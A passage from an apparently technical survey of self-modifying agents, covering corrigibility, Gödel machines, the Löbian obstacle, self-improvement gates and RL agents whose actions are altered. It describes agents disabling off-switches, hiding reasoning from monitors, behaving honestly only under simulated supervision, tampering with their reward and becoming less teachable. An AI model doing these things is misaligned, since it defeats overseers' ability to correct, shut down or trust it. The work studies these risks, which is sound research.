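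The requirement is a worst-case bound, so failing it does not prove that an assistant will disobey, but it is easy to construct a case where one would. Suppose an assistant scores one deference point at every step it waits and none after shutdown, and a human is about to switch it off. If it disables the switch, it loses 2 points now, plus penalties of less than one point each for the lost switch and the side effects. The deference points it can then collect are worth $0.9/(1-0.9) = 9$, so it scores higher by disobeying once and deferring from then on.

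*Corrigibility Transformation* avoids this by setting the agent's discount factor to 0, so that only the immediate reward counts. The reward for each action is its long-run value under the original goal if the agent were to refuse all updates, plus a small bonus $\delta$ if the agent accepts them. The agent can refuse updates without penalty. For the worker, working and refusing scores 6, and working and accepting scores $6 + \delta$. Blocking the employer's message lowers the score by 0.1, to at most $5.9 + \delta$. The worker therefore works and accepts. In tests on language models, adding the idea to the prompt made them much less likely to disguise their reasoning from a monitor that could shut them down.

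The Bellman equation still supplies the long-run values, but the agent no longer maximizes their sum over time. If blocking updates loses the agent no reward, it is indifferent between blocking and allowing them, so the designers must make sure that blocking always loses it some reward. Because the values are calculated as if the agent will refuse every update, this agent too would let the electric-car machinery break.

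## The Gödel machine: an agent that changes itself only on proof

The agents in the earlier cases know what each possible successor is worth. The realistic worker, for example, compares 6 for keeping $r_0$ with 0.6 for installing $r_1$. A real program would have to work out such values from the successor's code, and if it made a mistake, the program it became might be unable to correct it. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose work on self-referring statements inspired it.

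### A solver and a proof searcher

The machine's initial software has two parts that run side by side. The solver interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. The proof searcher looks for a program that would rewrite the machine's software, together with a proof that running this program is worthwhile. The rewrite may change anything in the software, including the proof searcher.

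The searcher starts from axioms stored in the machine, which describe how each hardware instruction changes the memory and what resources it uses, how the environment may respond, what the memory contained at the start, and which utility function $u$ the machine should maximize. The starting memory includes the machine's own code, which the axioms can describe without circularity because a program can print its own text. The searcher can extend a proof only with an axiom, a valid inference or a reading of the machine's own memory, so it can't add an invalid step.

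Before a rewrite, the machine must prove what Schmidhuber calls the *target theorem*:

$$u(\text{switch at time } t_1) > u(\text{do not switch at time } t_1).$$

The theorem specifies a time, $t_1$, because the situation changes while the machine is proving and checking. If the machine finishes checking before $t_1$, it waits until then and runs the rewrite. It doesn't have to calculate either utility, only show which is higher. For instance, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to change the code.

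The searcher runs many proof-generating programs in turn and gives each a share of the time equal to its prior probability, which is higher for shorter programs. If some program would find the proof in $n$ steps, the whole search takes at most a constant times $n$ steps. The constant can be huge, about a million for a program of twenty instructions with two possibilities each. But the machine can also rewrite the searcher, so it may later reduce this constant.

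### Why an approved switch is the best one available

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem shows that a machine can accept the first provable improvement without missing a better one. If the machine doesn't switch, it goes on searching, so the right-hand side of the target theorem already includes the value of every rewrite it would find later. A proof that switching is better therefore shows that it is better than waiting for any of those rewrites.

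Suppose the worker finds a rewrite that would raise its earnings from 0.6 to 0.7 per step but delete its proof searcher. The rewrite is worth 7, more than the 6 the worker would earn by never changing. But if the searcher would find a rewrite worth 9 one step later, not switching now is worth $0.6 + 0.9 \times 9 = 8.7$. The target theorem is then false, and the worker should keep searching.

Schmidhuber assumes that the axioms are consistent, but the argument requires them to be *sound*, meaning that they prove only true statements. Consistent axioms can still prove something false. The optimum also depends on the axioms and the initial proof searcher. A machine with weak axioms may never prove a target theorem, in which case it will run its initial software forever.

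The machine may also rewrite its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one. It is therefore a realistic agent in the sense of Everitt and co-authors, and whether it keeps its goal depends on what $u$ measures. If $u$ values work the way $r_0$ does, installing $r_1$ is worth 0.6, and no sound proof can show that the worker should install it. If $u$ is the total reward the worker receives, installing $r_1$ now is worth 9.6 and waiting one step is worth 9.24, so the worker can prove that it should switch. Schmidhuber accepts such outcomes. He expects that if repeating one pleasurable action maximizes reward, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

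### The Löbian obstacle

The value of switching also accounts for every rewrite the successor will make, so a proof of the target theorem covers all later generations. Schmidhuber regards this as a main advantage of the design. It also means the machine must reason about what its successor will prove.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve similar agents in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. They found that a theorem of the logician Martin Löb is an obstacle to this. Let $T$ be a proof system strong enough to reason about its own proofs. By Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true" only for statements $\varphi$ that it can already prove.

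The proof uses a sentence $\psi$ that means "if $T$ proves $\psi$, then $\varphi$". Suppose $T$ proves $\psi$. Then $T$ can also prove that it proves $\psi$, by checking the proof, and from these two results it can prove $\varphi$. By the starting assumption, $\varphi$ is then true. $T$ can carry out all this reasoning itself, so it proves that if it proves $\psi$, then $\varphi$. This is what $\psi$ means, so $T$ proves $\psi$ and therefore $\varphi$. If $\varphi$ is "0 = 1", the result is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency.

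Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show how this affects a simplified Gödel machine. Their agent has a default action, and departs from it only if it finds a proof in $T$ that another action is at least as good. Suppose it considers building a successor that works the same way and uses the same $T$. It would like to reason as follows:

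1. The successor will take either its default action or an action that $T$ proves to be at least as good.
2. If $T$ proves that an action is at least as good, then it is.
3. So the successor will do at least as well as its default action.

The agent can establish step 1 by reading the successor's code. It doesn't know which action the successor will choose, so it needs step 2 for every action. But by Löb's theorem, if $T$ proves step 2 for every action, $T$ also proves that every action is at least as good as the default. For a worker that scores by $r_0$ and works by default, $T$ would then prove that idling is at least as good as working, which is false. So if $T$ is sound, the agent can't complete the argument, even though anyone who believes $T$ is sound can see that the successor is safe.

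The obstacle applies to Gödel machines too, since a Gödel machine can't prove that its own proof system is consistent. Fallenstein and Soares add that it may be unable to prove any rewrite strictly better than not switching. This is because the machine can't rule out that its system is inconsistent, and an inconsistent system could "prove" anything, so if the machine doesn't switch, it might then find the best possible policy by chance.

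There are exceptions. Schmidhuber describes a machine that is busy with a long, unrewarded set-up phase when it could be earning the maximum by pressing a lever. Similarly, if the worker is idle during set-up, starting work now is worth 6, the most it can earn under $r_0$. Waiting a step is worth at most 5.4, even with a perfect successor, so the worker can prove that starting now is better without trusting any later version. It can also approve a successor whose program is to work at every step, because that successor's behavior doesn't depend on what it will prove.

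### An agent that trusts itself too much

We could give the agent step 2 as an extra axiom about its own system, but that system would then be inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with an agent that wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, it will be in the same position at the next step, and will then either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. It concludes that the button gets pressed either way, so it is fine to wait. It reasons the same way at every step and never presses the button. They call this the *procrastination paradox*. An agent that uses ordinary set theory can't approve waiting on these grounds, so it presses the button.

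The undiscounted Bellman equation has a similar flaw. If pressing the button is worth 1, the equation is $V = \max\{1, V\}$. The correct value, $V = 1$, is a solution, but waiting then attains the maximum as well as pressing does, so a greedy agent can wait forever and get nothing. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the equation becomes $V = \max\{1,\, 0.9V\}$. Waiting is now worth 0.9, so a greedy agent presses at once. Discounting prevents procrastination here, but it doesn't remove the Löbian obstacle, which arises for any utility function.

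### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest solution is for each successor to use a weaker proof system. Let $T_0$ be ordinary set theory, and let each $T_{n+1}$ be $T_n$ with the added axiom that whatever $T_n$ proves is true. An agent that uses $T_7$ can approve a successor that uses $T_6$, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent has only $T_0$ left and can't justify another rewrite this way.

Fallenstein found an endless sequence of sound systems in which each proves the next reliable, so an agent can justify any number of rewrites. This reliability covers only statements that some mechanically checkable condition holds at every time, such as "the AI has not destroyed the world by time $t$". Comparisons of discounted returns can take this form if the rewards and discounts are computable. The agent proves that at every time, its total so far plus the most it could still earn is at least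 the default's total so far. The goal "someone eventually presses a button" doesn't have this form, because no finite wait would show that it had failed.

Another option is to replace proof with probability. Paul Christiano and others designed a system that assigns probabilities to statements about itself, but Fallenstein showed that it procrastinates in almost the same way, so getting past Löb's theorem doesn't by itself make trust safe. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with the observation that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents who reason probabilistically. The paper sketches conditions under which agents that maximize expected utility keep their properties over time, though such agents give up certainty about their successors. In the proof-based approach, *Working through a small tiling result* gets an agent to approve its successor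 by adding an extra layer of proof before the successor's own search, but its author calls the result "still quite brittle".

Engineers have mostly replaced proof with tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents that rewrite agent code, and scores them on a benchmark. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which selects agents for further development by how well their descendants do. In *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025), Wu, Yin and colleagues require a statistical test for each rewrite and divide a fixed error budget among the tests. With a budget of 5%, for instance, the first test could have an error rate of 2.5%, the next 1.25%, and so on. If the tests are valid, the agent has less than a 5% chance of ever accepting a rewrite that doesn't raise its expected score on the chosen evaluation.

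### No procedure accepts exactly the improvements

Whether the agent uses proofs or tests, some procedure has to accept or reject each update. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, call this procedure a gate. They prove that no gate that always reaches a decision can be both *sound* (accepting only improvements) and *complete* (accepting all of them). They treat agents as programs, and a program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 on a certain input, and 0 otherwise.

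Let the current agent $p$ score 0. For any gate, Moser and colleagues construct an update $q$ that does the following:

1. It runs the gate on the proposal to replace $p$ with $q$.
2. If the gate accepts, it outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects, it outputs 1.

Kleene's recursion theorem lets a program refer to its own code in this way. If the gate accepts $q$, then $q$ scores 0 and is not an improvement. If the gate rejects $q$, then $q$ scores 1 and the gate has rejected an improvement. So no gate is both sound and complete. The same construction works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, provided some programs score higher than others.

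This is close to Rice's theorem, the 1953 result that no procedure can decide any nontrivial property of what programs compute. For a fixed current agent, being an improvement is such a property, and Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem about gates almost restates Rice's. Their proof adds an explicit example of an update that defeats the gate by predicting its decision. They also prove that no procedure can always find an improvement in a list of proposals that contains one, even if it can read the program that generates the list. The list can begin with an update that outputs 0 if the procedure picks it and 1 otherwise, followed by endless copies of $p$.

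Random decisions don't help if the gate must be right at least two-thirds of the time on every update, because a deterministic program could calculate the gate's probabilities and choose the more likely answer. Keeping the gate secret makes the bad update harder to find, but the update still exists. Letting the gate rewrite itself doesn't help either. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats a Gödel machine's program and proof searcher as parts of the state of one larger computation, which has the same limits. The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a human.

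If a Gödel machine's axioms are sound, it accepts only real improvements, but Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many of them. A program can list every improvement that a given system proves, but no program can list all true improvements, because some of them replace a program that runs forever, and no program can list all the programs that run forever. If the system missed only finitely many improvements, a program could list them all by adding the missing ones.

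### Bounded tests and drift

Schmidhuber argued that Rice's theorem matters little to a machine with a limited lifetime, since the theorem concerns infinitely many possible inputs. Moser and colleagues make a related point precise for a program that scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within $T$ steps. If the gate considers a fixed number of proposals, with a time limit for generating each, it can run every proposal for $T$ steps and pick one that improves the score, if any does. The update designed to predict the gate then fails, because running the gate takes longer than the $T$-step limit.

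The guarantee covers only the score with the time limit. To show how far this can depart from the true score, Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates for a benchmark with $2k$ tasks. At first the program solves every task, but too slowly for the test. Each update makes it solve one more task quickly and give up on another. With six tasks, the scores change as follows:

| Updates accepted | Solved quickly | Solved slowly | Not solved | Tested score | True score |
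|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With $2k$ tasks, the program ends up solving only half of them, all quickly, so its tested score rises by $k$ and its true score falls by $k$. None of these programs predicts the gate or tries to deceive it. Moser and colleagues recommend occasional tests with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss. A statistical guarantee like that of Wu and colleagues wouldn't prevent the drift if its evaluation had the same time limit, because every update improves the tested score.

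### What the Bellman equation assumes about successors

The Bellman optimality equation is correct only if whoever acts next earns $V^*(s')$. In the ordinary problem, we can prove this from outside, so the agent doesn't have to prove anything. An agent that treats its successors as part of the world, as Fallenstein and Soares put it, has to convince itself that they will behave well. This is true even if it leaves its code unchanged, because its later self is also a successor. Hibbard's agent always chooses itself because no other policy scores higher, but an agent that acts on proofs may be unable to prove this about itself.

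Such an agent can still use a recursion of the Bellman form if it replaces the true value of each successor with the highest value it can prove. Suppose the worker can choose between a successor that always works, which is provably worth 6, and one that will search for better ways to work. The second is worth 9, but the worker can prove only that it is worth at least 0. The worker therefore picks the first and expects $0.6 + 0.9 \times 6 = 6$, although the second would have earned it 8.7. The recursion gives the highest return the worker can prove, which can be lower than the highest it could get.

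## Agents that choose or learn imperfectly

An agent that changes itself only when it can prove the change is good may have to reject good changes. Relying on estimates lets it accept them, but the estimates will sometimes be slightly wrong. Everitt and colleagues' theorem that a realistic agent makes only harmless changes assumes that the agent always finds the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) keeps the rest of that model and examines how much an agent can lose if it makes small errors.

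### Four kinds of error

They define four kinds of imperfect agent:

- An *ε-optimizer* chooses slightly badly. Its expected return is at most ε below the best it could get.
- An *ε-misaligned* agent chooses perfectly, but its reward function is off by as much as ε at each step.
- An *ε-ignorant* agent chooses perfectly, but its probabilities for what it will observe next are off by as much as ε. Unlike the ignorant agent of earlier sections, it correctly foresees which policy its successor will follow.
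- An *impatient* agent chooses perfectly, but its discount factor $\gamma$ is lower than the correct one, $\gamma^*$.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no future is worth more than $1/(1-\gamma)$. The table gives the most that each of the first three agents can lose from step $t$ onward, valued at step $t$ by the correct standard. The last column uses $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. At this $\gamma$, the largest possible loss is 10.

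| Error in | Worst-case loss from step $t$ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | $\min\big(\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1},\; 1/(1-\gamma)\big)$ | 0.1 at step 1, 10 from step 45 |
| Reward function | $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ | 2 at any step |
| Beliefs | $2/(1-\gamma) - 2/(1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon))$ | 9.47 at any step |

For the impatient agent, let $k$ be $-1/\log_2\gamma$, rounded up to a whole number. The agent then loses at most

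$$(\gamma^*)^{k-1}\left[\frac{2}{1-\gamma^*} - \frac{2-\gamma^{1-k}}{1-\gamma}\right] - \frac{1}{1-\gamma^*}.$$

The worst case is a choice between early and late rewards. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the first seven steps of a constant reward are worth slightly more than all later steps together, so $k = 7$. The agent may therefore choose the full reward for about seven steps and nothing afterwards over nothing for seven steps and the full reward forever after. If the correct discount factor is 0.95, this choice loses about 8.5 out of a possible 20. If it is 0.99, the loss is about 87 out of 100.

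So an error in choice is the least harmful of the four at first, but it is the only one whose bound grows with time.

### How a small error in choice grows

Suppose that from step $t$ onward, the agent's successor earns $\delta$ less on average than it could. At step 1, this loss is worth only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$. Another policy could have acted the same way until step $t$ and then acted optimally, so the agent's return at step 1 is at least $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ below the best. For an ε-optimizer, the shortfall is at most $\varepsilon$. Hence

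$$\gamma^{t-1}\delta \le \varepsilon, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}}.$$

The loss also can't exceed the largest possible return, $1/(1-\gamma)$, which gives the bound in the table. In the example, the bound rises from 0.1 at step 1 to 0.74 at step 20 and 6.09 at step 40.

The worker can come close to this bound. Suppose that at step 1 it can irrevocably schedule a switch to $r_1$ at step 40. If it does, it will work until step 40 and idle from then on. Measured by $r_0$, the switch causes a loss of 6 at that step. Discounted back 39 steps to step 1, the loss is $6 \times 0.9^{39}$, or just under 0.1, so a worker that chooses an action whose value is within 0.1 of the best may schedule the switch.

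The worker gains nothing by doing this, but a common shortcut could lead it to do so. If the worker adds up only the next 39 rewards to save computation, keeping $r_0$ forever and scheduling the switch look equally good.

The switch must be irrevocable, because one step later the loss is worth 0.109, and a worker that still chose within 0.1 of the best would cancel it. Tětek and colleagues require the agent to choose well only at the start, when it picks its successor, and the successor need not check the plan again. They assume that an agent that can't modify itself stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best at every step, so its losses don't grow. The contrast between the two kinds of agent depends on this assumption, because a fixed program could also contain a plan to start idling at step 40.

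The bound on $\delta$ is an average over what the agent might observe, and the loss after a particular observation can be much larger. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent's first observation is a red light. A policy that earns nothing after a red light and acts optimally otherwise loses only $0.01 \times 0.9 \times 10 = 0.09$ at step 1, but after a red light it loses everything it could have earned from then on.

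### Why wrong knowledge does not grow in the same way

A misaligned worker that chooses perfectly would refuse the scheduled switch. Suppose it believes work yields 0.5 instead of 0.6. At step 1, the switch then appears to leave it about 0.08 worse off, and a perfect optimizer refuses even a tiny loss. Discounting shrinks a distant loss but never to zero.

More generally, the theorem for perfect agents applies to the misaligned agent's own reward function. The agent's successors act optimally according to that function at every step, so they repeat the agent's original error without adding to it.

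Suppose the agent's reward function is off by at most 0.1 per step. It misjudges the value of any policy by at most $0.1/(1-0.9) = 1$. It may undervalue the best policy by 1 and overvalue another by 1, so the policy it chooses can be worse than the best by at most 2. The loss reaches 2 if one action gives a reward of 1 and another gives 0.8, but the agent believes that both give 0.9 and always takes the second.

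Wrong beliefs can do more damage because their effects accumulate within a single plan. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 per step until it breaks, and the discount factor is 0.9. One way of running it is safe, and another breaks it with probability 0.2 at each step. An agent that believes the probability is 0.1 for both may choose the dangerous way, which is worth $1/(1 - 0.9 \times 0.8) \approx 3.6$ instead of 10. But if the machine is still running at step 40, the agent's expected loss from then on is the same as it was at step 1.

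### Heavier discounting makes the decay faster

The bound for an error in choice grows by a factor of $1/\gamma$ per step, so it grows faster for an agent that discounts more heavily. If the initial error is 1% of the largest possible return for each discount factor, the bound reaches its ceiling at step 460 when $\gamma$ is 0.99, at step 45 when it is 0.9, and at step 8 when it is 0.5.

Lowering $\gamma$ shrinks the bounds for wrong rewards and beliefs, because fewer future steps matter. Tětek and colleagues show that an agent with all four errors loses at most the sum of the four bounds. They note that changing $\gamma$ can sometimes improve this guarantee.

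In slides on the same work, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2021) attribute the problem to exponential discounting and call for alternatives. But with other weights that depend only on how far away a reward is, an agent's current preferences conflict with its later ones. Using a fixed end date and no discounting avoids both problems. A loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ then also counts as $\delta$ at step 1, so it can never exceed $\varepsilon$.

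### How much this should worry a designer

If the discount factor expresses what the designer cares about, the scheduled switch loses less than 0.1 of value and is not a serious problem. The result matters if the designer cares about step 40 as much as step 1 and used discounting only to make planning manageable. Tětek and colleagues expect this to be the usual case.

The bound also describes the worst case, so it doesn't show that an agent making small random errors will usually deteriorate. They do calculate losses from random errors in knowledge. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, they give environments in which the agent loses an average of about 0.5 from random errors in its reward function, or about 1 from random errors in its beliefs. They have no such result for errors in choice, and leave a full probabilistic analysis to future work.

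The model lets the agent install any successor at any time, and nobody can correct the agent afterwards. If the employer could notice the switch and restore $r_0$ after one idle step, the worker would lose 0.6 instead of 6. Limiting the agent's power to modify itself may offer less protection than outside correction, since Tětek and colleagues argue that an agent in a complex environment could, over a long time, combine small changes into almost any change.

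An agent may not be able to protect itself by knowing how error-prone it is, because any reasoning about its own errors would be subject to those errors too. Tětek and colleagues leave open whether an agent that could estimate its reliability more accurately would be more reluctant to change itself.

### When better scores damage learning

The bound for wrong beliefs stays constant only if the beliefs never get worse than $\varepsilon$. Self-modification could break this condition by damaging the agent's ability to learn. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study this possibility in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, which a journal published in 2026 as *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*.

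Their agent learns by choosing, from a set of possible rules, the one that best fits its data, and it can replace the set with a larger one. It makes a change whenever it can prove that the change immediately raises its utility, which might be its accuracy on the data it has. A Gödel machine must instead compare the whole future with and without the change.

Suppose the agent has six points on a line, each labelled "yes" or "no", and wants to predict the labels of new points. If it predicts "yes" above some threshold and "no" below it, it may get several of the six wrong. If it can instead use the sign of any polynomial of degree five, it can match all six labels. But it could have matched any other labels too, so the perfect fit is no evidence that its predictions for new points will be right.

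The *VC dimension* of a set of rules measures this flexibility. It is the largest number of points for which the rules can produce every possible labelling. It is 1 for the threshold rules, because a threshold cannot label a lower point "yes" and a higher one "no", and 6 for the polynomials of degree five.

Wang and colleagues call a problem learnable if, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some number of examples is enough to reach them, whatever the source of the data. They prove that the agent keeps this guarantee if and only if the union of all the sets of rules it could reach by modifying itself has finite VC dimension.

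If the VC dimension is at most $K$, a rule's error on $m$ examples differs from its true error by at most roughly $\sqrt{K/m}$, which the agent can make as small as it likes by collecting more data. If the VC dimension is infinite, then for every $k$ there are $k$ points that the reachable rules can label in every possible way. Some problems then need at least on the order of $k$ examples, and since $k$ has no limit, no fixed number of examples is enough for every problem.

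The condition has to cover the union of all the sets the agent could move among. A set containing a single rule has VC dimension 0, but an agent that could move among all such sets could end up with any rule. An earlier version of the paper limited each set separately, and the final version corrects this.

The condition concerns what the agent could reach, so a separate argument must show that it would go there. Wang and colleagues assume that the agent can always find a more flexible set that fits its data at least as well, and that its utility includes a bonus for flexibility. Each such expansion then provably raises the agent's utility, so it keeps expanding without limit. Without the bonus, an agent with six data points would have no reason to go beyond degree five until it received more data.

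The guarantee is also demanding. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often generalize well despite having far more capacity than the theory allows, but they argue that the risk accumulates when an agent expands itself hundreds of times. In one of their experiments, an agent that expanded without limit finished with a test loss of 0.409, compared with 0.350 for an agent with a limit. This shows that unlimited expansion can do harm, but not that it usually does.

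### Two gates

To prevent the damage, Wang and colleagues require every change to pass two tests. The first is a *capacity limit*: the new rules must belong to a fixed family with VC dimension at most $K(m)$, which depends on the amount of training data $m$. The second is that the change must lower the error on separate validation data by at least $2\varepsilon_V + \tau$. Here $\tau$ is the smallest real improvement worth accepting, and $\varepsilon_V$ is a margin such that, with high probability, the validation error of every rule in the family is within $\varepsilon_V$ of its true error.

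The old rule's validation error may be too high by up to $\varepsilon_V$ and the new rule's too low by up to $\varepsilon_V$. These mistakes can account for at most $2\varepsilon_V$ of the apparent improvement, so the true error falls by at least $\tau$. For example, if $\varepsilon_V$ is 0.02 and $\tau$ is 0.01, the validation error must fall by at least 0.05. An agent that starts with a true error of 0.3 can then make at most 30 changes.

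The validation test depends on the capacity limit, because no margin $\varepsilon_V$ would hold for all the rules at once without it. Given the limit, the agent can reuse the same validation data for any number of proposed changes, provided the designer fixes the family and both thresholds before looking at that data.

These gates protect learning only if the agent can't weaken them, and they don't cover every way of losing the ability to learn. Wang and colleagues show that moving the agent to a machine with fixed memory can make even the threshold rules unlearnable. The rules still have a VC dimension of 1, but a machine with a fixed number of internal states can't distinguish all the possible thresholds.

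### A proposal to keep agents teachable

In the position paper *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue more broadly that testing how a self-modifying agent behaves now is not enough, because it may later become unable to learn from correction. They call an agent *teachable* if it can still absorb new information from people, including revised goals, after any sequence of changes it is allowed to make.

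The earlier theorem supports part of this argument. It implies that if an agent's rules are very flexible and people can give it only a few corrections, the agent can treat each correction as an exception and leave the rest of its behavior unchanged. It doesn't imply that the agent will do this.

Wang and colleagues also suggest that an agent may have a reason to make itself less teachable if corrections tend to lower its utility. It might discard concepts such as consent because they don't help it earn reward, or give human feedback less weight. The theorem doesn't establish this. Discarding concepts makes an agent less flexible, so it could satisfy the condition on VC dimension and still lose the ability to represent what people are trying to teach it. An agent can also be an excellent learner and still resist correction, like the considering agent that avoids the user in the gridworld.

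The paper includes a small experiment as an illustration. One program stopped training at a preset limit, while another continued until its updates added up to more than twice as much. They reached almost the same accuracy, 91.7% and 91.5%. The same corrective training then raised accuracy on held-out data by 0.50 percentage points for the first program and 0.44 for the second. The 0.06-point difference is much smaller than the reported uncertainties of 0.39 and 0.33 points. The experimenters decided how long each program trained, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent would choose to become less teachable.

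Wang and colleagues propose testing directly whether a fixed amount of correction still changes an agent's behavior in new situations, and rejecting any self-modification that weakens this effect too much. They also suggest reserving some of the agent's capacity for future corrections. They accept that this may reduce performance, and compare it to keeping a safe braking distance.

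## Learning agents that can reach their own reward

The agents discussed so far mostly know how their world works and choose the best action, or nearly the best, according to some version of the Bellman equation. Most real programs start without this knowledge and learn from experience. What such a program does when it can change its own reward depends on its learning rule and on what it happens to try.

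### Two ways to learn values

*Q-learning* keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$. It then adjusts its estimate by a fraction $\alpha$ of the error:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\Big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big].$$

The first two terms in the bracket are the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation, with one observed outcome in place of an average. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state and $\alpha$ shrinks at a suitable rate, the estimates converge to $Q^*$. This holds even if the agent often acts at random while it learns.

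*Sarsa*, named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, replaces the maximum in Q-learning's update with the estimate for the action the agent takes next. It therefore learns the value of the policy the agent is following, including any random moves. If an agent moves at random one step in ten, Sarsa gives a low value to a path beside a pit, while Q-learning values the path as if the agent never moved at random. If the random moves gradually stop, Sarsa's estimates also converge to $Q^*$.

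Suppose the worker learns by either rule from the reward it receives, and knows which function it has installed. If it tries everything often enough, it learns to value working while installing $r_1$ at 9.6, and working while keeping $r_0$ for one more step at 9.24. These are the values of an agent that scores each step by the function installed at that step. Nobody has to program that goal, because the worker's reward always comes from the installed function. But a worker that never installs $r_1$ learns only that work is worth 6, and it keeps working.

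### When something alters the chosen action

An agent may also fail to carry out the action it chose, because a supervisor overrides it or because it has damaged itself. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) adds a function $P_A(a|\pi,s)$ to the Markov decision process, which gives the probability that an agent with policy $\pi$ executes action $a$ in state $s$. The function may depend on the whole policy, so it can represent a supervisor who inspects the agent's program before letting it continue.

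Langlois and Everitt prove in Proposition 2 that an agent that solves the Bellman optimality equations in this setting finds the optimal policy for the same problem without any alteration. The proof is immediate, because the equations contain the rewards, the transition probabilities and a maximum over next actions, but not $P_A$. They also prove that Q-learning converges to this solution, provided the agent records the actions it executes and keeps executing every action in every state.

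Suppose the worker has $r_0$ and gets one chance to earn an extra 0.2 by working with a faulty tool. Afterwards the damage makes it idle nine times in ten, whatever it chooses. A damaged worker earns 0.06 per step on average, so its future is worth 0.6. Q-learning values that future at 6, because taking the maximum amounts to assuming that the worker will work at every step. The worker therefore prefers using the tool, which it values at $0.8 + 0.9 \times 6 = 6.2$, to refusing it, which it values at 6. Using the tool is actually worth $0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.6 = 1.34$. More experience doesn't correct the error, since the damaged worker still earns 0.6 whenever it works.

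The ignoring agent in the gridworld makes the same mistake when it overlooks changes in its later behavior. An agent that makes this mistake has no reason to evade a supervisor, but also no reason to avoid damaging itself.

Other learning methods do take the alteration into account. Evolution strategies try many variants of a policy and favor those that collect the most reward, so they search for the policy that does best with the alteration in place. Whether Sarsa accounts for the alteration depends on which next action it uses in its update. *Virtual Sarsa* uses an action drawn from the agent's policy, and its estimates converge to the same values as in Q-learning. *Empirical Sarsa* uses the action the agent actually executes, and it accounts for alterations at later steps but not at the present one. Its equations may have no solution, but its estimates converge if one exists.

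Langlois and Everitt tested the methods on a task that an agent can do in simulation or in reality. Completing it honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a reward of −3.

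| Method | Setting chosen | In simulation | In reality | Reward in the chosen setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes honestly | Exploits | 3 |

Each method produced the same policy in all 100 training runs. Evolution strategies found the highest-reward policy, which behaves well in simulation but exploits the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low reward, because these methods make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

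In two further gridworlds, the agent could disable an off-switch in one and drink whisky that made its later moves erratic in the other. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa agents left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Agents trained with empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch but avoided the whisky. A designer can sometimes get the right behavior in both cases by choosing which action the agent records. If it records the move it intended instead of the erratic move it made, the effects of whisky become part of the environment, and a Q-learning agent learns to avoid the whisky.

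Ignoring altered actions doesn't protect the reward function, though. After the worker installs $r_1$, Q-learning updates its estimates with the new rewards just as it did with the old ones.

### Deciding what to learn from

A learner could instead check whether an experience would change it for the worse before learning from it. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, build such a check into existing learning programs. Their agent keeps a model $\hat R$ that predicts rewards, as well as its value estimates $\hat Q$. When a reward differs from the prediction by at least a set amount, the agent does the following:

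1. It trains two copies of itself for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
2. It runs each copy's policy for $n$ steps in a simulator or a learned model of the environment.
3. It scores both runs by its present estimates:

$$\hat G = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t \hat R(s_t,a_t) + \gamma^n \hat Q(s_n,a_n).$$

4. If the copy with the new experience scores at least as well on average, the agent keeps the experience. Otherwise it discards it and starts the episode again.

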